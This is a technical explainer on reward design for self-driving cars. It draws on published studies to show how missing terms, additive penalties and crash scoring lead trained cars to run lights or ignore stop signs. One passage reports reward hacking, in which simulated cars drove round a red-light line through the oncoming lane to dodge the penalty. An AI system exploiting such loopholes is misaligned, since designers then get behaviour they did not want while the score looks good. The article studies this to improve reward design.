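# Reward design for self-driving cars: why a goal of arriving ignores traffic rules, why added terms become unwieldy, and why copying good drivers is not enough

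## How a driving program is told what to aim for

Reward design means writing a formula for what a learning program should try to achieve. For a self-driving car, the formula assigns a number to what has just happened on the road, such as the car moving two metres along its route or touching another vehicle. Training then changes how the car drives to increase the total. Engineers use this method because nobody can write out in advance the right steering angle for every traffic situation. But a formula that scores driving is harder to write than it seems, because training raises the score whether or not the resulting driving is what the engineers intended. If the formula gives bad driving a high score, the car learns to drive badly.

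A self-driving car's software has to locate the road, other vehicles and traffic lights, and decide how to respond to them. Reward design concerns the second task. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. This takes far more driving, and causes far more crashes, than anyone could allow on real roads, so the training happens mostly in simulators.

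### One simulated drive

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia describe a driving simulation. They built it on a map of their own city, with 436 km of lanes, because they hope to run the result on a real car there. Each drive starts with 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres across. Copies of the same policy control all of them, an arrangement called self-play.

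The simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, the policy receives the car's surroundings as a list of numbers rather than a picture: the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the 200 nearest pieces of road, the colour of any traffic light, the car's own speed and distance from the lane centre, and the next two waypoints, which are points along the planned route about five seconds' drive apart. The policy then picks one of 13 steering angles and one of seven accelerations, from hard braking to hard acceleration. The simulator moves every vehicle accordingly, accounting for tyre grip.

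Now the reward function returns its number. It consists of several reward terms, each with a weight by which the program multiplies the term before adding it to the others. During training Sisask and colleagues drew most of the weights at random for each car and gave them to the policy as extra inputs, so that the simulated traffic would contain both careful and careless drivers. For testing they set the weights to their maximum, which gives these values:

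| What has just happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car reached a waypoint | +0.25 |
| It hit another vehicle or the edge of the road | −(1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second) |
| It crossed the line at a red light | −1 |
| It braked, accelerated or cornered harder than 3 m/s² | −0.01 per step |
| It moved along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 per step |
| It kept to the lane centre | about +0.0002 per step when exactly centred, −0.0024 when one metre off |
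| It pointed along the lane | up to +0.00006 per step |

There is no term for stop signs. The Tartu map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the researchers did not want the car to halt at a yield line when nobody was coming.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one drive. A smooth, perfectly centred drive of 20 seconds has 200 steps. If the car passes four waypoints, it earns 1.00 for those and about 0.10 from all the small per-step terms, so its return is about 1.10. Crossing one red light on the same drive lowers the return to about 0.10. If a car passes two waypoints and then hits another vehicle at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it loses 2 points and the drive ends with a return of roughly −1.45.

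Training aims to make high returns more likely. The policy gives each possible action a probability, which is close to arbitrary at first. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much return usually follows from a given situation. After a batch of drives, the training program compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the rest less so, in small changes that keep the process stable. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes this method and related ones across about 100 papers. One of the two Tartu networks went through the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor.

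The policy learns how to drive from rewards alone. It receives the colour of a traffic light as an input, but a red light affects what it learns only through the rewards that follow.

### Return and the discount factor

Most researchers do not add the rewards up quite so plainly. They let later rewards count for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, the return is

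G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

up to the end of the drive. The Greek letter gamma, γ, stands for the discount factor, usually a number just below 1. With γ = 1 the formula is the plain sum.

Suppose that arriving earns 100 points, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a tenth of a second. An arrival ten seconds away is 100 steps away, so it counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 points. An arrival a minute away is 600 steps away and counts for about a quarter of a point. If γ is 0.999 instead, the same two arrivals count for about 90 and 55 points. A change in the third decimal place can therefore determine whether a destination a minute away has any real effect on what the car does now. The length of the step matters just as much. With one-second steps and a γ of 0.99, the arrival a minute away again counts for about 55 points.

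Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. Sisask and colleagues treat driving as such a task. They cut each drive off after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, but add the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. A trip to a destination does have an end, and for such tasks the undiscounted sum is generally considered the right measure, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), a critical review of reward functions from 19 published papers. The review found that nearly all the papers discounted anyway, because it helps deep neural networks learn.

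Traffic differs on every drive, so one drive is weak evidence of how good a policy is. Training therefore adjusts the policy to try to raise its expected return, the average return over many drives.

### Costs are rewards with the sign changed

Many driving programs do not learn by trial and error. A conventional planner generates several possible paths for the next few seconds, computes a cost for each and chooses the path with the lowest cost. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the planner's formula might assign a cost of 8 to waiting behind it, because of the delay, and a cost of 5 to going round it, because the car must use the oncoming lane. The car would then go round. Multiplied by −1, these costs become rewards of −8 and −5, and reinforcement learning would push a policy towards the same choice. In both cases, whether going round is sensible depends on how well somebody chose the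 two numbers.

Knox and colleagues therefore treat the two problems as equivalent and extend their criticisms of reward functions to cost functions. Planning researchers report the same difficulty. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) observe that planners of this type are mathematically guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path, but that it is difficult to write a cost function under which that path resembles human driving. They add that, in practice, many groups rely on "tremendous engineering efforts" to tune the result.

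### Where an objective can come from

The most direct way is to write the formula by hand. An early and influential example is *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name. The paper's reward had five terms. The car earned one point for each metre of progress towards its goal and a twentieth of a point for each km/h of speed it gained. It lost two points for moving fully onto the pavement, two for moving fully into the opposite lane, and a small amount in proportion to any collision damage. The reward had no term for traffic lights or speed limits, and the car was free to ignore both in these experiments.

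Copying human drivers avoids the need to write a reward formula. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict what a human did in each recorded situation. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from observed driving a reward function under which that driving would have been a good choice. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* show the difference with an expert who drives across a city as fast as possible. A program that copies the expert memorises a right turn at a particular junction, which doesn't help it at junctions where the expert never drove. A program that infers the expert's objective might learn that the expert favours roads with few stop signs and high speed limits, and could look for such roads anywhere.

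Like a handwritten reward, the inferred reward is usually a list of measurable features, each with a weight. In the lecture notes' version, people still choose the features, and only the weights come from the data.

### Outcomes and behaviours

A reward term can measure an outcome, such as arriving or hitting something, or a behaviour that the designer believes will lead to good outcomes, such as staying in the centre of the lane. The standard textbooks advise rewarding outcomes. Knox and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which recommends measuring performance "according to what one actually wants to be achieved" and not by how one thinks the program should behave. The usual textbook on reinforcement learning gives nearly the same advice.

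This is because a behaviour can fail to produce the outcome it normally serves. One of the reward functions in the review penalised lane changes. Frequent lane changes often go with poor driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. A collision penalty does not have this problem, because avoiding collisions is itself part of what people want.

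Designers still ignore this advice. Knox and colleagues judged that at least 13 of their 19 papers rewarded behaviour, including passing other vehicles and steering straight ahead. The Tartu reward also includes small amounts for keeping to the lane centre and pointing along the road. Designers reward behaviour because rewarding only arrival gives the training program very little evidence of which decisions helped, and a ten-minute trip in steps of a tenth of a second contains 6,000 of them. Extra reward for behaviour that should help, called reward shaping, gives the policy something to learn from along the way.

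At the other extreme, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on outcomes alone in *Waymax*, a paper about another driving simulator. The policy received −1 for each step in a collision, −1 for each step off the road, and zero otherwise. They chose this reward for simplicity and did not offer it as a model of good design. A car that stopped at once and stayed put would earn zero, the highest possible return, if nothing hit it.

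The line between outcome and behaviour is not always obvious. Running a red light at an empty junction hurts no one, so somebody who cares only about crashes would class stopping there as a behaviour. Knox and colleagues hold that obeying the law makes a drive better in itself, and on that view a red-light penalty measures an outcome. The choice depends on what people want from the car, which simulation cannot determine.

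### Tests and benchmarks

Researchers also need numbers to compare finished policies, which they can get from open-loop or closed-loop tests. An open-loop test plays back a recorded human drive and compares the path the policy proposes at each moment with the path the human took. The car in the recording always follows the human's route, so the policy's mistakes have no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine where the car goes and therefore what the policy observes next. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, compares open-loop testing to "stepping into a video replay" in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Reinforcement learning needs a closed loop because the policy learns from the consequences of its own actions.

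The two tests can rank the same programs in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues ran both on UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, and on a simple rule-based program that follows the lane centre and adjusts its speed to the gap ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the simple program 0.30. In closed loop, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the simple program 0.73. With vehicles that reacted to the car, the scores were 0.67 and 0.76, though this comparison may favour the simple program because similar rules controlled the other vehicles. The open-loop score measures closeness to a human's path and the closed-loop score measures things like collisions and progress, so the size of UrbanDriver's drop means little. The important finding is the change in ranking, which shows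 that a program can predict human driving very well and still drive worse than one that follows a few simple rules.

Three simulators supply much of the published evidence.

- **CARLA** is a free simulator that renders streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather, and gives the car simulated camera images and other sensor readings. Its public Leaderboard sends each entry along set routes and, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, awards a driving score: the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.
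- **nuPlan**, the subject of the paper by Karnchanachari and colleagues, combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a simulator for open-loop and closed-loop tests. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side of it, progress, speed limits and comfort.
- **Waymax**, which Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google DeepMind built, starts from nine-second excerpts of real traffic and represents road users as moving boxes, without camera images, so that it runs very fast. All its measures are closed-loop, and they include collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route.

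A benchmark score is separate from the reward function, and a policy may be trained with one formula and tested with another. But whoever writes the score also has to decide which aspects of driving count and how much each one counts.

Companies disclose little about the objectives they train their own cars on. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes in general terms a system made up of a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance. A Semafor report, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025), said the post revealed "a little more of its secret sauce". Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from published research, which is also incomplete. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and the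 conditions that ended a drive. The reviewers had to write to the authors about the other nine.

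## Why a reward for arriving leaves out the traffic rules

Suppose a designer wants a car to reach its destination without wasting time, and writes a reward function that adds 100 points for arriving and subtracts 0.1 points for each second of driving. A lawful trip takes 600 seconds, including three red lights of 40 seconds each, so its return without discounting is 100 − 60 = 40. Driving straight through the three lights shortens the trip to 480 seconds and raises the return to 100 − 48 = 52.

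The car would learn to run red lights through ordinary training. On some early drives it runs one by chance. If nothing hits it, it arrives 40 seconds sooner than if it had waited and earns 4 more points. The training program then makes running red lights more likely, and no term in the formula deducts points for it.

Running red lights is dangerous, so the designer adds a penalty of 200 points for a crash. A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses the 100 points for arriving. If each light the car runs carries a 1% risk of a crash, the risk over three lights is just under 3%, and the expected loss is about 8 points. Running the lights also saves two minutes, which are worth 12 points. The expected return is therefore about 44, against 40 for the lawful trip, so the best policy is still to run the lights.

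The risk would vary between junctions. Suppose instead that one of the three is busy, with a 5% chance of a crash, and the other two are empty. Running all three lights now returns about 38, which is worse than obeying them. Waiting at the busy junction and running the lights at the empty ones returns 48, which is better than either. Under this reward, a red light matters only as evidence that other vehicles may be crossing. A larger crash penalty would make the car more careful at the busy junction but would not change its behavior at the empty ones, where there is no one to hit.

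Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute, an aspect of good driving that no term measures, as a warning sign in a reward function. Quoting an earlier paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and others, they write that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference" to the thing omitted. In their example, a car rewarded for progress, with no term for the passenger's experience, may learn to accelerate and brake violently. If the invented reward had no penalty for time, it would be indifferent to red lights in this sense, because a trip that obeyed them and a trip that ran them would both earn 100. But obeying traffic rules usually takes time, so once there is a penalty for each second, a formula that leaves out red lights gives the car a reason to run them.

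The same thing can happen in a benchmark's score. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) points out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while in nuPlan running a red light can raise the score. The nuPlan score ignores red-light violations, penalises hard braking as uncomfortable and strongly rewards progress.

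### The 2017 CARLA reward

The reward in the original CARLA paper is an early published example of such an omission. Dosovitskiy and colleagues print it in full in their supplement. With "old" for the previous step and "new" for the current one, it reads:

r = 1000 (d_old − d_new) + 0.05 (v_new − v_old) − 0.00002 (c_new − c_old) − 2 (s_new − s_old) − 2 (o_new − o_old)

Here v is the speed in km/h, c is the collision damage, and s and o are the fractions of the car overlapping the pavement and the opposite lane. The paper describes d as the distance travelled towards the goal in kilometres, but the order of the subtraction makes sense only if d is the distance remaining. The factor of 1000 converts kilometres to metres.

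Every term measures the change since the previous step, so a car loses 2 points for moving fully onto the pavement, loses nothing more for staying there, and regains the 2 points when it moves off. The same holds for the opposite lane. Over a drive that starts and ends in the correct lane, both penalties cancel out, apart from the effect of discounting.

The collision term is harder to interpret because the paper gives no unit for damage. Knox and colleagues assumed that damage ran from 0 to 1, in which case wrecking the car would lower the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a large penalty may explain why their car hit pedestrians comparatively rarely, so the damage figures were probably much larger than 1.

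The researchers deliberately simplified the task by leaving out traffic lights and speed limits, and did the same for the two other driving methods in the paper. The results cannot show that such a car runs red lights, because the researchers recorded collisions and driving on the pavement or in the wrong lane, but did not count red-light violations. The car also drove too badly for its behaviour at traffic lights to reveal much about the reward. After the equivalent of 12 days of practice, it reached its destination on 89% of straight, empty routes in the town where it had trained, but on only 14% of longer routes and 7% of longer routes with traffic. On those last routes it strayed into the opposite lane about once every 180 metres.

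Researchers still use rewards this bare. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained cars with a "simple" reward that covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. Their "complex" reward added terms such as comfort and alignment with the lane.

### Even "arriving" is hard to write down

The car receives the invented reward only at the destination. The obvious alternative is to reward progress along the way. Knox and colleagues consider a term equal to the fraction of the route the car covers at each step, so that a complete trip adds up to 1.

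Knox and colleagues then compare two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway and leaves the passenger there. The other cancels half of its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 0.5, so the progress term ranks them as equal. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, as presumably would any passenger. The CARLA reward has the same flaw, since both services would average 500 points on one-kilometre trips.

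Rewarding only arrival ranks these two services correctly, but it gives a car that stops 50 metres short of the door no more reward than one that never leaves. Knox and colleagues suggest that the term should perhaps measure how much the passenger benefits from being where the car stops. That benefit is probably lowest far from both the starting point and the destination. It also depends on facts the car is unlikely to have, such as whether someone going to a chemist's needs urgent medicine or wants a snack. They propose that passengers could tell the service when a trip is important, and otherwise expect only a coarse estimate of the benefit.

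Even a designer who only wants the car to arrive has to decide what counts as arriving and how much reward to give for a partial trip.

### The Tartu experiment

The self-play study by Sisask and colleagues offers better evidence than the 2017 experiment about traffic rules missing from a reward. Its cars could cover much of a city route with few collisions. Its reward has a term for red lights but none for stop signs or pedestrian crossings.

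The researchers aimed to follow, on a much smaller scale, Gigaflow, the self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Each of their two networks has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. One network, called Deep Sets, condenses each group of nearby objects into a short summary and keeps a memory of earlier moments. The other, a Transformer, compares all the objects with each other but uses only information from the present moment. The Transformer trains more slowly, so it completed only 57 years of driving in the time Deep Sets completed 630.

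The training traffic included vehicles from bicycles to buses, parked cars, and pedestrians who crossed the road along fixed paths, both at marked crossings and elsewhere. All traffic lights were off in half of the drives. In the other half, each light started in a random state and changed at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds. A red light was therefore probably a poor sign of cross traffic, and the penalty for running it was the main reason to stop.

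The researchers tested both networks on three sets of CARLA routes and on Waymax. The violation rates in the table come from the first set of routes.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA driving score, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA driving score, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
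| Red-light violation rate | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violation rate | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Waymax score | 93.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| Waymax drives with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Missing rules explain only part of the gap. The Tartu cars left the planned route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios, often by turning the wrong way at a junction, and got stuck in 17%. Some got stuck while overtaking, when the car and an oncoming vehicle both braked and neither made room. The researchers examined 56 failures on Waymax and traced most to poor judgement of space, such as driving too close to the road edge, or to vehicles that appeared in front of or inside the car at the start.

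Traffic violations still lowered the Tartu cars' scores considerably. On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed 50% more of each route than Deep Sets but scored no better, because its infractions reduced its score by more. Collisions were not the main cause. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian, which the researchers consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

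### Stop signs without a term

CARLA penalises failing to stop at a stop sign, so its tests show whether the Tartu cars stopped at signs that had never affected their reward.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, either no other vehicle was at the junction or its path didn't matter, as when the car was turning right and the other vehicle came from the right. In 24%, the car stopped to let another vehicle through, but before or after the sign rather than at it. In the remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

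Most of this fits the invented example. The car stops when there is something to avoid and otherwise keeps going. Under the Tartu reward, a car that stops for three seconds at an empty junction misses out on up to 0.0075 points for moving along the lane and reaches its next waypoint later, and no term makes up for this. The dangerous 14% are a different kind of failure. In those cases, the risk of a collision gave the car a reason to stop under its own reward, but it had not learned to do so reliably.

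Gigaflow had almost no stop-sign violations, which may be because its reward penalized running stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list such penalties among their reward terms, but Sisask and colleagues found conflicting statements about stop lines in the Gigaflow paper and are not sure what its reward contained. Gigaflow also had a larger network and far more practice, and it trained on CARLA's own maps. The comparison is consistent with the missing term causing the violations, but it cannot prove that.

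A more direct test used 63 specially built scenarios on the Tartu map. In each, two vehicles approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The Transformer policy controlled both vehicles, which would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

There were no collisions, but the vehicle on the side road, behind the stop line, gave way as the law requires in only 41% of the scenarios. In the other 59%, the vehicle on the main road gave way. The researchers then reran the scenarios with the stop lines hidden from the policy. The outcome changed in only one, where the side-road vehicle began to give way once its stop line was hidden. The cars had learned to avoid each other, apparently without using the stop lines.

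### Pedestrian crossings

The reward also had no term for letting pedestrians cross. The car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios in which a pedestrian was waiting beside a marked crossing. When the pedestrian was walking across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of scenarios, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front of the pedestrian in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, which gives 85%. This is generous, since a pedestrian may not enjoy having a car pass close behind. Even so, the difference between 85% and 39% fits a policy that avoids hitting people and has no other reason to let them cross, because a pedestrian who stands still is in no danger from a passing car.

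It is less obvious why the car stopped for waiting pedestrians as often as it did. One plausible reason is that the pedestrians in training never reacted to traffic, so someone at the kerb might step out at any moment. Slowing down could then prevent a collision.

The behaviour of other road users in training can matter as well as the reward. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own reward function. It also trained a driving policy with the same vehicle reward, but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On 80 difficult scenarios full of interactions with other road users, the jointly trained policy scored 67.5 and the other one 54.2. More realistic pedestrians in training might therefore remove some of the Tartu car's inconsistency around pedestrians without any change to its reward. The scores do not show whether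 either policy obeyed the rules at crossings.

### Red lights with a term

Although red lights did have a penalty, the Transformer ran them more often than stop signs. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations and found two causes.

About 84% of these violations came from a difference in definitions. During training, a car lost a point if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. In these cases the car crossed the line while the light was green or yellow, as the training rule allowed, but was still short of the junction when the light turned red.

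In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the car drove round the stop line. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, but not across the oncoming lane. The car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and entered the junction without losing the point. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a loophole to earn a high return through behaviour the designer did not want. The designers wanted to stop cars entering the junction against the light, but penalised touching a red line instead. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow, whose lights and penalty they believe to be very similar, committed so few violations.

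None of this means that penalties fail to influence the cars. The Tartu training records show that they do. Because most weights varied from car to car, the researchers could compare cars that cared about different things:

- Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road did so more often, though above a weight of 0.25 there was no further improvement.
- In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1. With weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, such vehicles would be in just under a fifth of all pairs.
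- Cars given a target slightly to one side of the lane centre mostly drove close to that target.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an equivalent result for traffic lights in Gigaflow, where lowering the red-light weight makes the same trained policy more likely to run red lights to achieve other goals.

### Rules that emerge and rules that do not

Some lawful driving appeared without its own reward term. In 128 scenarios from the Tartu study, a car started in the wrong lane shortly before a turn and had to change lanes first. It turned from the wrong lane only once. For right turns it usually changed lanes almost at once, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before turning. Together with the 63 junction scenarios without a collision, this is good evidence that a designer does not need a separate term for every rule. A car that turns across the lane beside it is likely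 to hit something, so a penalty for collisions discourages such turns.

However, collision avoidance alone does not explain the lane result, because the route and the lane terms in the reward already included part of the traffic law. The route planner used a map in which two lanes connect only if a vehicle may legally drive from one to the other, and the waypoints followed the planned routes. The car was also rewarded for staying in the centre of its lane and pointing along it.

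The junction result is limited because both vehicles ran the same policy. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on the cooperation of others. In CARLA, where a different program drives the other vehicles, two of the Transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it failed to give way at a four-way stop. Distelzweig and colleagues similarly found that, with both of their rewards, their cars did worse among vehicles that followed a standard car-following formula than among copies of themselves. The gap was larger with the complex reward.

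A car trained to avoid crashes can therefore learn to follow the rules that prevent them, if breaking those rules was often dangerous in training and the car could observe the danger. Examples include giving way to a vehicle that is about to cross the car's path and turning from the correct lane.

A reward for arriving cannot be expected to teach a car to follow traffic rules when nobody is near. Stopping at a deserted stop sign or waiting for a green light with no traffic in sight only delays the car. Longer training would not fix this, because the policy would get better at avoiding these delays. The same applies to the speed limit on an empty road, except where driving faster makes the car more likely to leave the road or brake too late.

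The reward leaves out priority rules for a different reason. Two cars that meet at a junction avoid a collision if either of them waits, so the collision penalty does not favour the legal order over the reverse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that cars trained only by driving with one another, known as self-play, can develop effective conventions that are incompatible with those of people. On a real road, a car that expects main-road traffic to give way would be dangerous even if it had never crashed in simulation.

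Such a reward also leaves out courtesy to people who are in no danger. When a car fails to stop for a waiting pedestrian, the pedestrian loses time, but the reward depends only on what happens to the car.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, whose vehicle reward follows Gigaflow's. They caution that traffic rules and more detailed right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out, and they suggest adding terms for them. Some order did emerge without a reward for it. When they increased the number of simulated pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked in groups and in the same direction as their neighbours.

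Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer, or teaching the traffic code explicitly through extra reward terms or examples of human driving. A penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross would be fairly easy to add. Giving way at a stop line is much harder to score, and the researchers have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has done it. A car that enters the main road ahead of another vehicle may have had plenty of room, or it may have forced the other driver to brake. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the other vehicle would have moved if the car had waited.

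## What a penalty for breaking a rule must cost

The obvious way to fix a reward that leaves out red lights is to add a penalty for running them. Suppose the designer of the invented reward subtracts 5 points each time the car crosses the line on red. The car still loses 0.1 points for each second of driving time, so it loses 4 points by waiting at a 40-second light, and it scores higher if it waits. At a 90-second light it loses 9 points by waiting, so if the junction is empty, it scores higher if it takes the 5-point penalty and drives through. The penalty therefore works only for waits of up to 50 seconds.

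This happens because the program adds the terms together. Most driving rewards have the form

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each f is a term and each w its weight. A large enough gain on one term therefore makes up for a loss on any other. The designer meant to forbid running red lights, but the sum turns the rule into a price, here 50 seconds of travel time. In the Tartu reward, the price of running a red light is four waypoints, or about 20 seconds of driving.

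### The break-even penalty

At the break-even penalty, running the light and waiting for it give the same expected return. Any larger penalty makes the car wait. If time costs w points a second, the wait lasts T seconds, running the light causes a crash with probability q, and a crash costs L points, the break-even penalty is

P = wT − qL

In the invented example, L is about 275 points: 200 for the crash and roughly 75 that the car would have earned on the rest of the trip. Keeping L at 275 throughout gives these values:

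| Cost of time per second | Wait | Empty junction | 1% risk of a crash | 5% risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 s | 4 | 1.25 | none needed |
| 0.1 | 90 s | 9 | 6.25 | none needed |
| 0.2 | 40 s | 8 | 5.25 | none needed |
| 0.2 | 90 s | 18 | 15.25 | 4.25 |

The red-light penalty has to be largest at empty junctions, where running the light is least dangerous, because at busy ones the crash penalty already provides most of the deterrent. The right size also depends on reward terms unrelated to traffic lights. For example, if a designer doubles the penalty for each second of travel to stop a car from driving too slowly, a 5-point red-light penalty can enforce a wait of only 25 seconds instead of 50.

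If the car loses 0.1 points for each second of travel, a penalty of 1,000 points is large enough that the time saved by running a working red light would never be worth it, but the car would also wait nearly three hours at a light stuck on red. If it misjudged the yellow and crossed on red at one junction in a hundred, it would lose an average of 10 points at each set of lights, enough to justify a detour of 100 seconds to avoid one. Ranking the law strictly above travel time would remove the need to choose a penalty, but the car would then never leave the broken light.

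Removing the time penalty does not solve the problem either, because discounting also lowers the value of a later arrival. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step and steps of a tenth of a second, an arrival worth 100 points is worth about 55 from a minute away. Waiting 40 seconds at a red light there lowers this to 37, a loss of 18 points. Ten seconds from the destination, the same wait loses about 30. If the penalty for running a red light were 20 points, the car would therefore wait at the first light but run the second.

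Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this problem in Gigaflow by changing the simulator. They kept every red light to ten seconds or less, so that a car with a high red-light weight never gained by running one. They also switched off the small time penalty whenever a car stood still, which made cars more willing to wait. In the benchmarks, the trained cars generally waited at much longer red lights too. The researchers attributed this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, so it probably cannot tell a wait of ten seconds from one of sixty. But the waiting depends on what the cars met in training as well as on the penalty, so further training with 90-second lights and the same reward might undo it.

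### Is a crash better than staying parked?

Knox and colleagues examined the penalties that researchers had set for crashes. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: all 13 they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of these to study most closely.

For each of the ten papers, they tried to calculate the return of three imaginary drives: one where the car arrives safely, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. They did not discount future rewards, assumed that the car incurred no needless penalties while it drove well, and took the trip to be 1 km long where a paper gave no usable length. The calculation worked for nine papers. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible.

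Almost anyone would rather have a car stay parked than start a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

The seven included the 2017 CARLA reward and the reward from CIRL, a 2018 system that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They also included the reward from a 2020 system by Wang and colleagues, in which a network chose manoeuvres and a planner worked out the path. The two rewards that ranked the drives correctly were LeTS-Drive's (2019), for driving through crowds, and one by Isele and colleagues (2018), for crossing junctions with a blocked view.

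| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the survey's appendix prints −516. Its formula and its later results both require about −2,342, so the printed number seems to be a slip.)

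The usual cause is a reward that adds points for driving at every moment but subtracts points for a crash only once. CIRL's reward adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car earns those 100 points back in less than a fifth of a second, and it earns 18,000 points in the half-trip before the crash. Wang and colleagues' reward subtracts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, but a parked car also loses thousands of points for failing to keep to its target speed.

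The test depends on assumptions about speed, distance and damage, but most of the gaps are too wide for these assumptions to change the result. In the CARLA reward, for example, the damage figure would have to exceed 25 million, whatever its unit, before the crash scored below staying parked. One of the seven rewards should be exempt because it came from a racing video game.

### How many crashes would a reward tolerate?

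LeTS-Drive and Isele and colleagues put a certain crash below staying parked, but every real trip carries only some risk of a crash. Knox and colleagues' second test finds the level of risk at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. They call this the indifference point. If p is the share of trips that arrive safely and G is the return, then at the indifference point

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

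In the survey's example, the reward is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for arriving. The equation becomes −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25. Driving would therefore have a higher expected reward than staying parked for any car that completed more than one safe trip for every three crashes.

The researchers then convert p into a distance, which is easier to compare with human driving:

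km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The fraction gives the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip before the crash. If trips are 1 km long, the example gives 0.33 + 0.5, or 0.83 km per crash.

Under LeTS-Drive's reward, driving and staying parked score equally at 1.02 km per crash. Under the reward by Isele and colleagues, they score equally at 0.11 km per crash. The other seven rewards have no such point, because even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

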